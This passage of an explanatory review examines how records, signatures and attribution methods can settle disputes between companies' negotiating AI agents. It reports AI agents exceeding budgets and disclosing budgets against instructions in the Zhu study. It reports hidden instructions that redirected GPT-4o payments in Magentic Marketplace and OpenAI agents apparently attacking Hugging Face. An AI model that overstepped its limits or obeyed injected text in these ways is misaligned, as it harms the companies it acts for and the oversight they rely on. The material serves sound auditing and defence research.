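Sello records that a call took place but does not check whether the whole exchange makes sense. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) addresses this for investigators who receive the records of an A2A exchange after an incident and cannot access the companies' live systems.

The software captures selected data during the exchange, such as the Agent Cards, the requests and responses, the task states and the artifacts. It also records how these are related, for instance which card led to the address the agent contacted. It hashes every record and relationship, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, and signs the root together with a hash of the complete file. The investigator verifies the signature and recomputes the hashes. If either check fails, the software rejects the file without interpreting it. Otherwise, it applies a set of rules and reports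 whether the records are consistent, indicate a specific anomaly, or are insufficient to decide.

The researchers tested six rules, each based on a known type of attack. One looks for an agent that chose a card imitating a trusted one, and another looks for a capability that the card never declared. For each rule, they ran 20 exchanges with the problem and 20 similar ones without it, using the official A2A software and a small language model that chose the agent's actions. The rules detected the problem in all 120 exchanges that had one, identified the right record each time, and raised no false alarms in the other 120. The median time was 1.6 milliseconds per exchange, and about 31 milliseconds in a separate test with 1,000 hashed records and relationships.

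In another setting, the software checked only the signature and hashes, not the rules. All 240 files passed, including the 120 with a planted problem, because those 120 accurately recorded exchanges in which something had gone wrong.

The perfect score is limited evidence, because the researchers wrote both the rules and the test cases and ran everything on one computer. They did not systematically test whether the software detects tampering after a record is signed, although the cryptography gives good reason to expect that it does. They also treat events that the software never captured, and false records that agree with each other, as out of scope. In the valve purchase, A2A-ForensicTrace could show that the message "accepted" has not changed since it was captured. None of its six rules concerns offers or prices, so it would find nothing wrong with the exchange.

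### One signature or two?

Figuera compares Sello with seven other ways to issue receipts for agents' actions. In most of them, the operator's side signs the receipt. In Agent Receipts, the agent's platform signs. In Pipelock, a separate program next to the agent signs, and in AgentROA and Attested Intelligence, a gateway or proxy does. A program outside the agent can expose an agent that misreports its own actions, but it does not protect the supplier from the buyer, which runs both the program and the agent.

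In Signet, an open-source project for MCP, both sides sign. Since version 0.4, the MCP server has had its own key and signs receipts for its responses. Figuera's table marks Signet as lacking a signature by the receiving service, which is hard to reconcile with his own description of Signet. His claim that Sello is the only scheme in the comparison with such a signature therefore deserves some caution.

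For the valve purchase, the difference between these approaches is in what each company can prove against the other:

| Who signs | What the buyer can prove against the supplier | What the supplier can prove against the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer only | Nothing | What the buyer stated |
| Supplier only | What the supplier stated | Nothing |
| Each signs its own account | What the supplier stated | What the buyer stated |
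| Both sign the same terms | That the supplier approved the terms | That the buyer approved the terms |

Two separate accounts may contradict each other, so both companies need to sign the same terms. They can do this by making each message refer to the one before it. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) describe such a sequence in *From Conversations to Commitments* for Talea, a design for deals between companies' agents. The seller signs an offer, the buyer signs an acceptance containing the offer's hash, and the seller signs a confirmation containing the acceptance's hash. Only the three messages together count as evidence of a commitment. The sequence works like a hash chain that the companies take turns writing, so neither can change an earlier message without invalidating the other's signature.

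Like AP2's signed mandates, the hash would have shown which offer the buyer's agent accepted. However, Talea is only partly built. Its agents can converse in a test system run by one operator, but the gateways that would sign commitments exist only as a specification.

### Why the last to sign has an advantage

Joint signatures create a new problem, because messages travel one at a time. Suppose the buyer's agent signs an acceptance of Offer A at €48,000 and sends it. Until the supplier confirms, it holds the buyer's signature while the buyer has nothing in return, which in effect gives the supplier a free option. It can confirm and hold the buyer to €48,000 if the price of steel falls that afternoon, or stay silent and sell the valves to somebody else if the price rises.

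Reversing the order would give the buyer the same advantage. Having the buyer acknowledge the confirmation does not help either, because the buyer could withhold the acknowledgement.

Computer scientists call this the problem of fair exchange. An exchange is fair if, at the end, either both parties have what they were promised or neither has gained anything. In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange between two parties who may cheat unless they use a trusted third party. Their proof relates fair exchange to consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree when any of them may fail. Intuitively, in any sequence of messages, one party is the first to hold everything it needs, and it can stop at that point.

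There are several ways to deal with this:

- **A third party handles every deal.** Both companies send their signatures to a marketplace or notary, which releases them only when it has both. This is fair as long as the third party is honest and available, but it delays every purchase.
- **A third party steps in only when something goes wrong.** The companies exchange messages in a form that lets it complete or cancel the deal if one side stops responding. Most deals then finish without it.
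- **The companies release their signatures gradually.** Each reveals a small part at a time, so a party that stops early is only slightly ahead. This needs no third party, but it takes many messages, works best if both have similar computing power, and makes the exchange only approximately fair.
- **The companies agree on a deadline.** Their contract could say that a confirmation counts only if a particular transparency log has added it by 14:10. Both can then check whether it did, with the log acting as the third party. The supplier can still wait and watch the market until 14:10, so the deadline should be short.

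Without such an arrangement, even an honest buyer may not know whether it is free to buy elsewhere. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that the buyer cannot tell from a deadline in the offer whether the deal is off, because the supplier may have confirmed in time and the message may still be on its way. In Talea, the buyer therefore sets aside the money before it sends the acceptance, and releases it only when it receives a signed notice that the supplier has closed the offer. This prevents the buyer from promising the same money twice. But if the agent's whole budget were €50,000, a supplier that sent no notice could leave it with €2,000 to spend elsewhere.

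Companies that trade regularly may not need a cryptographic solution, because a supplier that exploits being the last to confirm every time steel prices change will soon lose the customer. Fair exchange matters more between strangers, and for agents that negotiate so many small deals that no person notices a pattern of late confirmations.

### Valid signatures on false or incomplete records

All these methods protect a record after somebody has made it. Zhao shows why they cannot establish that nothing is missing. A buyer might claim that its agent made no unapproved commitment above €50,000 in October. Its log contains 40 acceptances below the limit, every signature is valid, and an outsider holds a checkpoint. If the agent had also accepted a €51,000 offer without approval, through an email account that the logging software did not cover, the log would look the same. An auditor who has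 only this log therefore cannot confirm the buyer's claim.

The claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. If a supplier holds an authentic acceptance for €51,000, and a complete record of approvals contains no approval for that deal, the claim is false no matter what else is missing. To confirm it, the auditor would need a record outside the buyer's control that every commitment had to pass through. Without such a record, the auditor can compare the log with bank payments and delivery notes. A payment without a log entry suggests an omission, and an entry without a delivery might be invented.

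A company can reduce omissions by blocking any action its software has not yet recorded. K-Veritas, a tool by Keita and Homan, does this by committing an entry before each listed action takes effect, and it has a separate service sign the log. The tool stops an agent from skipping entries for actions that go through it. The company could still run a second agent without the tool, and Keita and Homan acknowledge that it cannot stop somebody who controls the computer's operating system.

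False entries are harder to prevent when the signer benefits from them. Eberhardt and Habiba note that their design does not stop an organisation from signing false statements through its own gateway. Joint signatures help because the other company will normally refuse to sign terms it did not agree to, but they don't help if the two companies collude. A buyer and supplier that wanted to inflate their sales figures could have their agents negotiate the sale of 1,000 imaginary valves, sign every message and publish the hashes in a transparency log. The signatures and hashes would all verify, so an auditor would discover the fraud only by checking whether the valves existed.

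## Can two organisations join their records without revealing secrets?

Even if a buyer and a supplier each keep a complete, signed log, an auditor may be unable to match the entries. The buyer's log might list the valve purchase as order 7731, accepted at 14:05:12, while the supplier's lists it as task T-204, accepted at 14:05:14. If the two companies made three deals that afternoon, the auditor has to guess which entries belong together. The companies could give the auditor their full logs, but that would reveal the buyer's spending limit and the supplier's lowest acceptable price.

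### The broken attribution chain

Reid and colleagues call it a broken attribution chain when agents from different organisations have dealt with each other and nobody can join the organisations' records. This can happen even when each organisation oversees its own agents well, because nothing connects their logs.

Zhao uses an example to show how much the connection between records matters. An auditor has to decide whether each email an agent sent to outsiders fell within an approved grant of permission. For one email, the logs of the agent, a server and a gateway agree on the recipient and the hash, and the server's log includes the user's approval. The auditor can confirm that this email complied because the three logs were written separately and match. For another email, the agent's log lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the server's log. The server's log for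 that hour also disappeared during a storage migration, so the auditor has no records to match.

The remedy that Reid and colleagues propose is a federated audit infrastructure, which combines segments of each organisation's log into one trail. It has three parts:

- A shared identity layer links every agent to a principal that any counterparty can check. Without it, the trail could lead to an agent that belongs to none of the participants.
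- Each participant signs the segment covering its own agents' actions.
- A common log lets every participant detect later changes.

In the valve purchase, both segments would use the same identifiers for the agents and the deal, so an auditor could match the buyer's entry to the supplier's. The segments need not contain the underlying data. For example, an entry in Nguyen and Husain's system includes the agent, model, time and tool, but only a hash of the tool's inputs.

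However, a plain hash protects a price poorly. There are only 2,001 possible prices between €40.00 and €60.00, so the supplier's computer could hash them all in a fraction of a second and look for the match. To prevent this, the buyer has to attach a long random number to the price before hashing it, and keep that number secret until it wants to disclose the price.

Reid and colleagues also recommend that each agent issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either commits. If the buyer's acknowledgement had listed €48,000 and the supplier's €51,000, the companies could have stopped the purchase instead of auditing it.

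### Who would run it?

Somebody has to maintain the identity layer and host the common log. If one company or marketplace runs the orchestration layer (the software that assigns tasks to agents and passes messages between them), it is the natural choice. But a buyer and a supplier that deal directly over A2A may have no such operator, and neither is likely to want the other to host the log.

Companies can run such infrastructure themselves when their interests align. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. All of them wanted to catch the same criminals. A buyer and a supplier who disagree about €3,000 have no common aim, so they need to agree on the arrangement before a dispute starts. Reid and colleagues also find that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting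 identity systems from different vendors.

Fortunately, the two companies can make the most important connection without an operator, because their messages can contain it.

### An acceptance with the hash of Offer B

In Talea, the design by Eberhardt and Habiba, each reply contains the hash of the message it answers. For the valve purchase, the messages could look like this (the short hashes are invented):

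| Message | Signed by | Content | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | Supplier | 1,000 valves at €48, freight included, total €48,000 | 41ce |
| Offer B | Supplier | 1,000 valves at €47 plus €4 freight, total €51,000 | b7d2 |
| Acceptance | Buyer | Accepts b7d2 | 90fa |
| Confirmation | Supplier | Confirms 90fa | 2e61 |

When the buyer disputes the invoice, the auditor takes the two offers from either company's files and computes their hashes. Only Offer B produces b7d2, so the buyer's agent accepted Offer B at €51,000. If the acceptance had contained 41ce instead, the supplier could not have billed that amount. Both companies already have all four messages, so neither has to reveal a secret to establish which offer the agent accepted. The buyer can investigate separately and privately whether its agent broke the €50,000 limit.

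The hash also shows which version of an offer an internal check covered. Eberhardt and Habiba describe a gap in which a company checks one offer for compliance and its agent then accepts a revised one. If the buyer's manager had approved the offer with hash b7d2 and the supplier then raised the freight to €4.50, the revised offer would have a different hash, and software could detect that the approval did not cover it.

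The companies still have to agree in advance on when a confirmation creates an obligation, as Eberhardt and Habiba point out. Ordinary code should insert the hash, because an agent could attach the wrong one.

### What Talea requires of a shared record

Most purchases involve more than one conversation. The buyer may ask several suppliers for prices, and a haulier or an auditor may join later. Eberhardt and Habiba of IBM built Talea to examine whether a shared record, open to every authorised participant, would help in such cases. Talea uses A2A for the agents' tasks and stores their conversations with the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. Each account has its own collection of signed records, and a record can cite another by its address and hash.

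The researchers set six requirements and compared them with what the protocol provides:

| Requirement | What it means for the valves | What the AT Protocol provides |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | The supplier can check which account signed the acceptance | Signing keys, but no proof that the account holder may bind the buyer |
| Shared, attributable record | Both companies can retrieve the signed offers and replies | Signed records, but no guarantee that anyone keeps old versions |
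| Published formats | Both use the same fields for price and freight | Common formats, but not their commercial meaning |
| Binding to exact content | The acceptance identifies Offer B | References by hash, but each company must keep the offer |
| Discovery and changing participation | A haulier's agent can join later and read what it is entitled to see | Profiles and indexes, but no complete history or common order of events |
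| Controlled access and release | The haulier cannot read the buyer's limit | Nothing for individual records |

Eberhardt and Habiba's first finding is that a protocol designed for social media supports five of their six requirements. They caution that this is not an independent test, because they wrote the requirements and chose the protocol themselves. The protocol does not support the sixth requirement, which is the difficult one for companies. Other participants may already have copied a published record by the time its author deletes it, so a company has to check what a record discloses before publishing it.

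### One airline and three hotels

The researchers then worked through an invented case. After a flight disruption, an airline needs 300 rooms for one night and has a budget of 200,000 UAE dirhams (AED). No single hotel can house everyone, so the airline's agent negotiates with three of them.

| Hotel | Rooms | Opening price per room | Total at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | AED 640 | AED 76,800 |
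| B | 100 | AED 580 | AED 58,000 |
| C | 80 | AED 650 | AED 52,000 |

Hotel A eventually comes down to AED 600, which brings the three deals to AED 182,000, within the budget.

The hotels compete, so none of them may see another's offer, the total budget or the number of rooms still missing. A hotel that learned late in the evening that the airline was 80 rooms short could raise its price. Talea's design therefore keeps three separate conversations, with no references between them. Only the airline has the record that links the conversations and shows why it paid the hotels different prices.

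The second finding is that each hotel can retrieve only its own conversation with the airline, which gives it the same evidence as if the two had simply exchanged signed messages and kept copies. Only the airline can see all three deals. Better access controls would not change this, because the separation comes from competition between the hotels, not from the technology. The study did not examine companies that cooperate on one deal and agree to share its record, such as a buyer, a supplier and an inspection firm, so the finding might not apply to them.

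The third finding concerns the airline's own staff and systems. A finance agent that joins a week later could retrieve the three conversations and the linking record, even if the agent that planned the bookings is no longer running. That might be useful, but the airline could get the same evidence by keeping three ordinary logs and saving the link between them. Eberhardt and Habiba therefore call this a possible benefit rather than an established one.

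### How a counter-offer can reveal a rival's price

Talea's design places a checkpoint between the agent that holds the airline's secrets and the agent that communicates with the hotels. The checkpoint releases only approved values, such as the date and the number of rooms. The fourth finding is that the checkpoint works for fixed information but not for bargaining.

When Hotel A asks for AED 640, the airline offers AED 560. If the airline is negotiating with only one hotel, it could be following a fixed rule, such as offering 12.5% below the opening price, and Hotel A would learn nothing about anyone else. If it is negotiating with three hotels, it might offer AED 560 because Hotel B has offered AED 580. If Hotel A works out that the airline always offers AED 20 less than its best alternative, it can calculate Hotel B's price. The message contains the same number in both cases, so a filter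 on outgoing messages cannot tell them apart.

Eberhardt and Habiba give a minimal example of the problem, a request for 20 + *s* rooms, where the secret *s* is either 0 or 1. The request passes every format and range check, but the recipient learns the secret from the number of rooms.

A person could set each counter-offer, but then the agents would no longer be bargaining. A company could also accept some leakage and limit how much each message may reveal, or replace bargaining with a sealed-bid tender whose rules it announces beforehand. Talea includes neither the limit nor the tender.

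### The experiment the study proposes

Eberhardt and Habiba did not measure any benefit from the shared record, and they do not claim one. They checked the commercial controls with small models of the rules, which show, for instance, that agents can overspend if somebody removes the budget check. These models do not compare a shared record with separate ones.

The proposed experiment would compare agents that use Talea with agents that exchange signed messages directly. Both groups would have the same authority checks, budgets, retention rules and links between deals, so any difference in results would come from the form of the record. The tasks would cover a steady relationship between two companies, a participant who arrives late, companies that share a deal, and the case of the competing hotels.

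The researchers would mainly measure what share of the records needed to establish a decision can be retrieved and verified by a participant. They would also measure how long a participant takes to find out the true outcome after an interruption, how many actions are duplicated, and how much work it takes to add a new participant. They would interrupt the systems at awkward moments, such as after a hotel has confirmed but before the airline has been told. They now expect a benefit mainly inside one organisation, a much narrower claim than their original one.

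### Private logs with shared hashes

Some disputes depend on facts that the messages between companies do not contain. The supplier might want evidence that a manager approved €51,000, and the buyer might want evidence that the supplier had set 1,000 valves aside. In the simplest arrangement, each company keeps its log private, gives the other a hash of it, and reveals individual entries if they disagree. If both companies hash their records of the agreed terms in the same format, they can also detect a mismatch without revealing any entries.

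Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a more elaborate version in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). Their recorder encrypts the content of every event and keeps its hash in a separate record. When one agent gives work to another, the receiving agent can also link the two logs by recording the hash of the event in the sender's log that started the work. After every 100 events, the software combines the records into one 32-byte hash and publishes it on a blockchain. In a dispute, the company releases the key to a single event. The auditor decrypts that event and checks it against the published hash, while the other events stay secret.

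The recorder added a median of about 48 microseconds per event, and each event took up 512 bytes, not counting the encrypted content. Based on a test network and assumed fees, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events is projected to cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The prototype ran mostly on simulated events on one computer, and the researchers did not test it against simpler alternatives such as signed digests. The blockchain is useful mainly to companies that have not agreed on anyone to trust. The researchers think companies that can agree on an auditor in advance may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping service.

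A company may lose the content or refuse to release a key, so the two companies should agree beforehand on how long to keep the data and what happens if one of them refuses. Selective disclosure also depends on cooperation. If a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, whoever receives the key can read all 100 events in it.

### Records held by a mediator

A marketplace that handles both sides of a deal can keep one record of everything, so there are no logs to join. Both companies have to trust it with that record, and often with their secrets.

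Cognizant's demonstration shows how this could work for prices. Fixed code called the arbiter receives the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum, and neither side sees the other's number. If the maximum is at least as high as the minimum, the arbiter sets the price halfway between the seller's minimum and either the buyer's maximum or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. For a trip with a catalogue price of $1,050, a buyer's maximum of $1,000 and a seller's minimum of $910, the price is $955.

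Cognizant acknowledges that the final price can reveal information about the private limits. With this formula, each side can work out the other's limit to within a cent. The buyer knows its own maximum is $1,000, so it can calculate the seller's minimum as 2 × $955 − $1,000 = $910. The seller can calculate the buyer's maximum in the same way. Either side could protect itself by reporting a false limit, and the arbiter has no safeguard against that.

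The arbiter could also become a bottleneck, since no deal can close while it is down. Cognizant expects that independent companies trusted by both sides would have to run such services. Its own arbiter is a demonstration with no reported measurements of speed or cost.

### Proofs that reveal one fact

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) used such proofs to show that a client's order was below a $10 million cap without disclosing that it was worth $7.35 million.

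The method starts with a commitment, a number that fixes a secret value without revealing it. For a value *v* and a random number *r*, the commitment is *C* = *vG* + *rH*, where *G* and *H* are public constants. Anyone can subtract *C* from cap × *G* to get a commitment to the cap minus the value. The prover shows that both the value and this difference lie between 0 and about 4.3 billion. If the value exceeds the cap, the proof fails because the negative difference wraps round to an enormous number in this arithmetic.

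In the valve purchase, the total is known and the limit is secret, so the buyer would run the calculation the other way round. Its manager signs a commitment to €50,000. For Offer A, the buyer's software proves that the limit minus €48,000 is not negative. For Offer B, the difference is −€1,000, so the software cannot produce a proof. The buyer should allow a proof only for the offer it wants to accept, because a supplier that could request proofs for one total after another would soon find the limit.

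A 608-byte proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to verify on one ordinary processor, so speed is not the main obstacle. Neither MCP nor A2A has a standard place for such a proof, so Gopalakrishna had to add one to each. The system was also designed mainly for agents within one organisation.

A more basic weakness is that the proof is about the committed number, which may differ from the one in the company's real records. Gopalakrishna proposes that a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it runs, read the value and create the proof. Tests of this step used a simulated authority instead of real secure hardware.

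Proofs about a whole chain of delegation are further from practical use. Surapani and colleagues note that such a chain has several issuers and includes permissions that can't be expressed as a range of numbers. They consider it an open question what such proofs could establish, what resources they would need, and whether they would be fast enough for audits.

Other questions need judgement, such as whether the buyer's instructions encouraged its agent to ignore freight. For these, *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts a language model in a secure enclave. One party sets the questions, the other supplies the private data, and the model returns signed answers without releasing the data. The paper's tests involved software code rather than purchases, and the quality of an audit depends heavily on the model.

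| | Private logs with shared hashes | Record held by a mediator | Proof of one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Each company | The mediator | Each company |
| What the other side learns | The entries opened in a dispute | What the mediator releases, and what the price reveals | The proven fact |
| Reported cost | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, plus $2.30 per 100,000 events for publication | None reported for Cognizant's arbiter | 7.2 milliseconds and 608 bytes per proof |
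| Main weakness | A company can lose or withhold an entry | Both sides depend on the mediator | The proven number may not match the company's records |
| Maturity | Prototype, mostly simulated events | Demonstration by one company | Prototype, mainly for use within one organisation |

A manufacturer and a supplier that trade regularly could start with private logs, since they only need to exchange hashes and agree on when to reveal an entry. A proof would be worth the extra work if the buyer wanted to show that an order was within its limit without revealing the limit, even to an auditor.

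## When a deal goes wrong, can the cause be traced to one side?

An auditor who can match the buyer's records with the supplier's should be able to tell which agent sent which message, but that does not explain why the deal went wrong. The buyer's agent may have miscalculated on its own, or it may have relied on something the supplier's agent wrote. Experiments with negotiating agents have produced both kinds of failure.

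### What goes wrong when agents negotiate

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate the prices of 50 products from a set of electronic devices, vehicles and properties. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Each of nine models played both roles, against the other models and against itself. The budget was set at five levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. A negotiation that reached 30 rounds without a deal counted as a rejection.

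The agents' instructions told them not to buy above the budget or sell below cost. All nine models broke both rules at least occasionally:

| Model | Deals above the buyer's budget (%) | Deals below the seller's cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
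| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

Models exceeded the buyer's budget only when it was below the retail price. This included the lowest budget, where no acceptable deal existed and the buyer's agent should have walked away. Some weaker models instead kept bargaining until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller's agent had stated its minimum price.

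Some buyers' agents also paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues found that this often began when the seller's agent asked about the budget. The buyer's agent disclosed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller's agent then based its price on that figure. Such a purchase would pass a check of the final price against the budget.

An auditor may also find no identifiable mistake behind a bad price. The researchers compared deals in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides with deals in which the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced it on one side. The buyer paid 14% less when GPT-3.5 was the seller and 2% more when it was the buyer. The weaker agent may have bargained a little worse in every round, leaving no single message to blame.

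*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a whole market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, asked about prices and services, and paid for one of the proposals it received. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and seldom choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order in which offers arrive can therefore be the main cause of a poor purchase, and an auditor can discover this only if the log includes arrival times.

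The researchers also put false claims and hidden instructions into some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o, hidden instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest business. The same text can thus cause a loss with one model and none with another, so both the text and the choice of model contribute to the loss. (The valve dispute could not have happened in this market, because a payment had to quote the identifier of the proposal it accepted.)

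Developers have since replaced most of these models. The gap between stronger and weaker models also appeared in a later experiment with real goods, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the internal marketplace described earlier. NDTV reports that it took place in December 2025 and that each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and the employees exchanged goods according to one of them. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers earned an average of $2.68 more per item if their agents ran on Opus, the stronger of two models, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average deal was worth about $22, so these differences are noticeable. The reported results cover only prices and numbers of deals, so they do not show whether newer models still exceed their budgets.

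### Who acted, and what caused the loss

Signatures and matching records can establish who acted, but without them, even that can take days. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns an attack rather than a negotiation. The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

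To find out what caused a loss, an auditor has to ask whether the outcome would have changed if a particular agent had acted differently. This is called counterfactual attribution. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a common definition of it. Take a failed run and replace the action at step *t* with a better one that the agent could have taken. Leave everything before that step unchanged and run the rest again. If the run now succeeds, step *t* was a decisive error. The root cause *t*\* is the earliest decisive error:

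*t*\* = min { *t* : correcting step *t* makes the run succeed }

In the valve purchase, the buyer's agent could have avoided the dispute by writing "Offer A accepted", or by asking at the start for a single price with everything included. The supplier's agent could also have avoided it by sending only Offer A. The definition selects the buyer's opening request only because it came first. This may be useful to an engineer who wants to fix a system as early as possible, but it is an arbitrary way to decide which company should bear €3,000.

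The definition also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as success. The buyer regards a €51,000 bill as a failure, while the supplier may regard it as a good sale.

### When the same word has two meanings

A single root cause is especially hard to find when the two companies define a term differently. Suppose "price" includes freight in the buyer's system but not in the supplier's. If Offer B lists a price of 47.00 and freight of 4.00, the buyer's agent multiplies 47 by 1,000 and leaves out the freight. Each agent has followed its own company's definition, and the two logs match word for word.

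This is a simple example of the failures between agents that Reid and colleagues describe, which no single organisation's controls can reach. To find the error, an auditor has to compare the companies' definitions as well as their logs, so each company needs to keep the version it was using on the day of the deal. Other terms can cause the same problem. A delivery date could be the day the valves leave the factory or the day they arrive, and "accepted" could mean that a company has agreed to an order or only that its system has received it.

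Changing either company's definition would have prevented the loss, so counterfactual attribution alone cannot show which company was at fault. A company is at fault only if the two had agreed on a definition and it used a different one.

### How accurately can software find the mistake?

Reading a long log by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. They usually report two measures, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the method identifies the responsible agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the decisive step.

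Much of this work began with Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents based on GPT-4o, each with one step labelled as decisive. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best of the original methods, which asked a language model to read the log and identify the agent and step at fault, found the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

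Step-level accuracy has since improved. Jin and colleagues compared their own method, ReCast, with others on the benchmark's two parts, one with agent teams that an algorithm assembled and one with a hand-built team:

| Method | Algorithm-built teams (%) | Hand-built team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first step | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| CHIEF, which builds a map of causes from the log | 39.8 | 24.1 |
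| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

ReCast gives the log to a language model and takes the model's internal numerical state at each step. A small network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, then ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the root cause. ReCast doesn't need access to the models that produced the log, so in principle a buyer could use it on an exchange with a supplier whose model the buyer cannot inspect.

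ReCast found the right step in 91.4% of runs on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other runs from the same benchmark. High accuracy therefore seems possible when new failures resemble those in the training data. A company that buys similar parts every week might eventually collect enough examples, but somebody would first have to investigate hundreds of failed deals and label their causes.

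Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent has changed less. When Du and Chen repeated the original methods with another model, Qwen2.5-72B, the best one found the right agent in 51.1% of runs. An auditor could use such a method to decide where to look first, but it is too unreliable to determine who should pay.

Part of the difficulty may lie in how benchmarks label the cause of a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations. In its tests, language models did well when the researchers collected several answers from each model and allowed for more than one valid explanation. Du and Chen also found that in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, a supervising agent stayed silent through the decisive error, but the benchmark blamed a different agent. If several explanations are defensible, each company in a dispute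 can choose the one that suits it.

The runs in Who&When also come from agents working together on one task, whereas a supplier's agent has different aims from the buyer's and may try to mislead it.

### How Audita divides responsibility

Du and Chen's own method, Audita, does not look for a single culprit. They designed it mainly for robots in factories and warehouses, but it can examine any recorded outcome that people can define precisely. It works as follows:

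1. Each agent signs its messages. A message contains the hashes of the earlier messages it acts on and states what effect it is meant to have.
2. A recorder stores the messages in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. After a loss, somebody defines the outcome to examine, such as "the buyer is committed to more than €50,000". Audita collects the verified messages that lead to this outcome.
4. It discards messages whose intended effect never happened, such as an offer that the supplier withdrew before anyone replied.
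5. It looks for the smallest sets of actions or omissions that made the difference, and grades them.
6. It reruns the exchange without each supposed cause. It reports the cause only if the outcome then disappears or becomes sufficiently less likely.

The grade of a set of causes is

*ρ* = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

where |*X*| is the number of actions or omissions that have to change together, and |*W*| is the number of other events that have to stay as they were for the change to make a difference. A company's responsibility is the highest grade of any set that includes one of its actions.

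Suppose the buyer had two agents and both accepted Offer B. Removing one acceptance would still leave the buyer above its limit, so both must be removed to prevent the loss, and each gets a grade of 1/2. If only one agent accepted Offer B, removing either the offer or the acceptance prevents the loss. Each is then a cause by itself with a grade of 1, so both companies have a grade of 1. The grades are not shares of the loss and need not add up to 1.

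Since a deal always requires something from both sides, Audita also checks who breached a duty. Its report covers the duties that applied, any breach, whether the breach made a difference, and the harm. For example, if the companies had agreed that the price field must include freight, the supplier breached a duty by leaving it out, but if they had agreed that the buyer must add up every listed cost, the buyer breached a duty by failing to do so.

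When Du and Chen changed only the agents' duties and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents. Two companies that have not agreed on their agents' duties could therefore each apply Audita to the same record and blame the other.

### What Audita guarantees

Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds a participant culpable if its recorded conduct complied with its duties. Such a participant can still be a genuine cause of the loss because of what others do. For example, a dishonest agent could send a harmful command only if it first receives a certain harmless message, which makes the sender of that message a cause. But this leaves evidence that identifies the dishonest agent. If someone deletes records, Audita reports a wider range of possible grades and lists what is missing. It does not clear whoever deleted them.

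They also prove that no standard based on the record alone can both clear everyone who complied and catch every wrong output that caused harm, because an agent can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake.

These guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- The auditor can rerun the software exactly.
- All influence between the participants passes through the recorded channel. If a manager at the buyer and a salesperson at the supplier had settled the freight by phone, Audita would know nothing about it.
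- Nobody has stolen a signing key.

The second assumption will often fail in trade between companies, where people at both firms know each other. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to an unrecorded channel in one test, Audita failed to attribute some of the responsibility but did not blame anyone wrongly.

### How Audita performed

In the first main test, Du and Chen had a team of language models solve school mathematics problems, with faults introduced deliberately. They then measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones (0 is perfect). Audita, which had no access to the correct answers, had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as a judge and 0.223 for the strongest alternative, which calculates a Shapley value (an average of what each participant contributes). On the smallest model they tried, this alternative did better than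 Audita.

In 138 of the 145 failures, one agent made a mistake and another, which was supposed to combine the answers correctly, failed to correct it. A method that identifies only one responsible agent would have missed a cause in nearly all of the failures.

The second test used simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. Audita graded all five main types without error, including accidents with two causes, each sufficient on its own, and accidents in which somebody failed to send a stop command. In 300 accidents with no culprit, it named none. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "none". A chatbot asked who was at fault in a failed deal will therefore probably name somebody, even if nobody was at fault.

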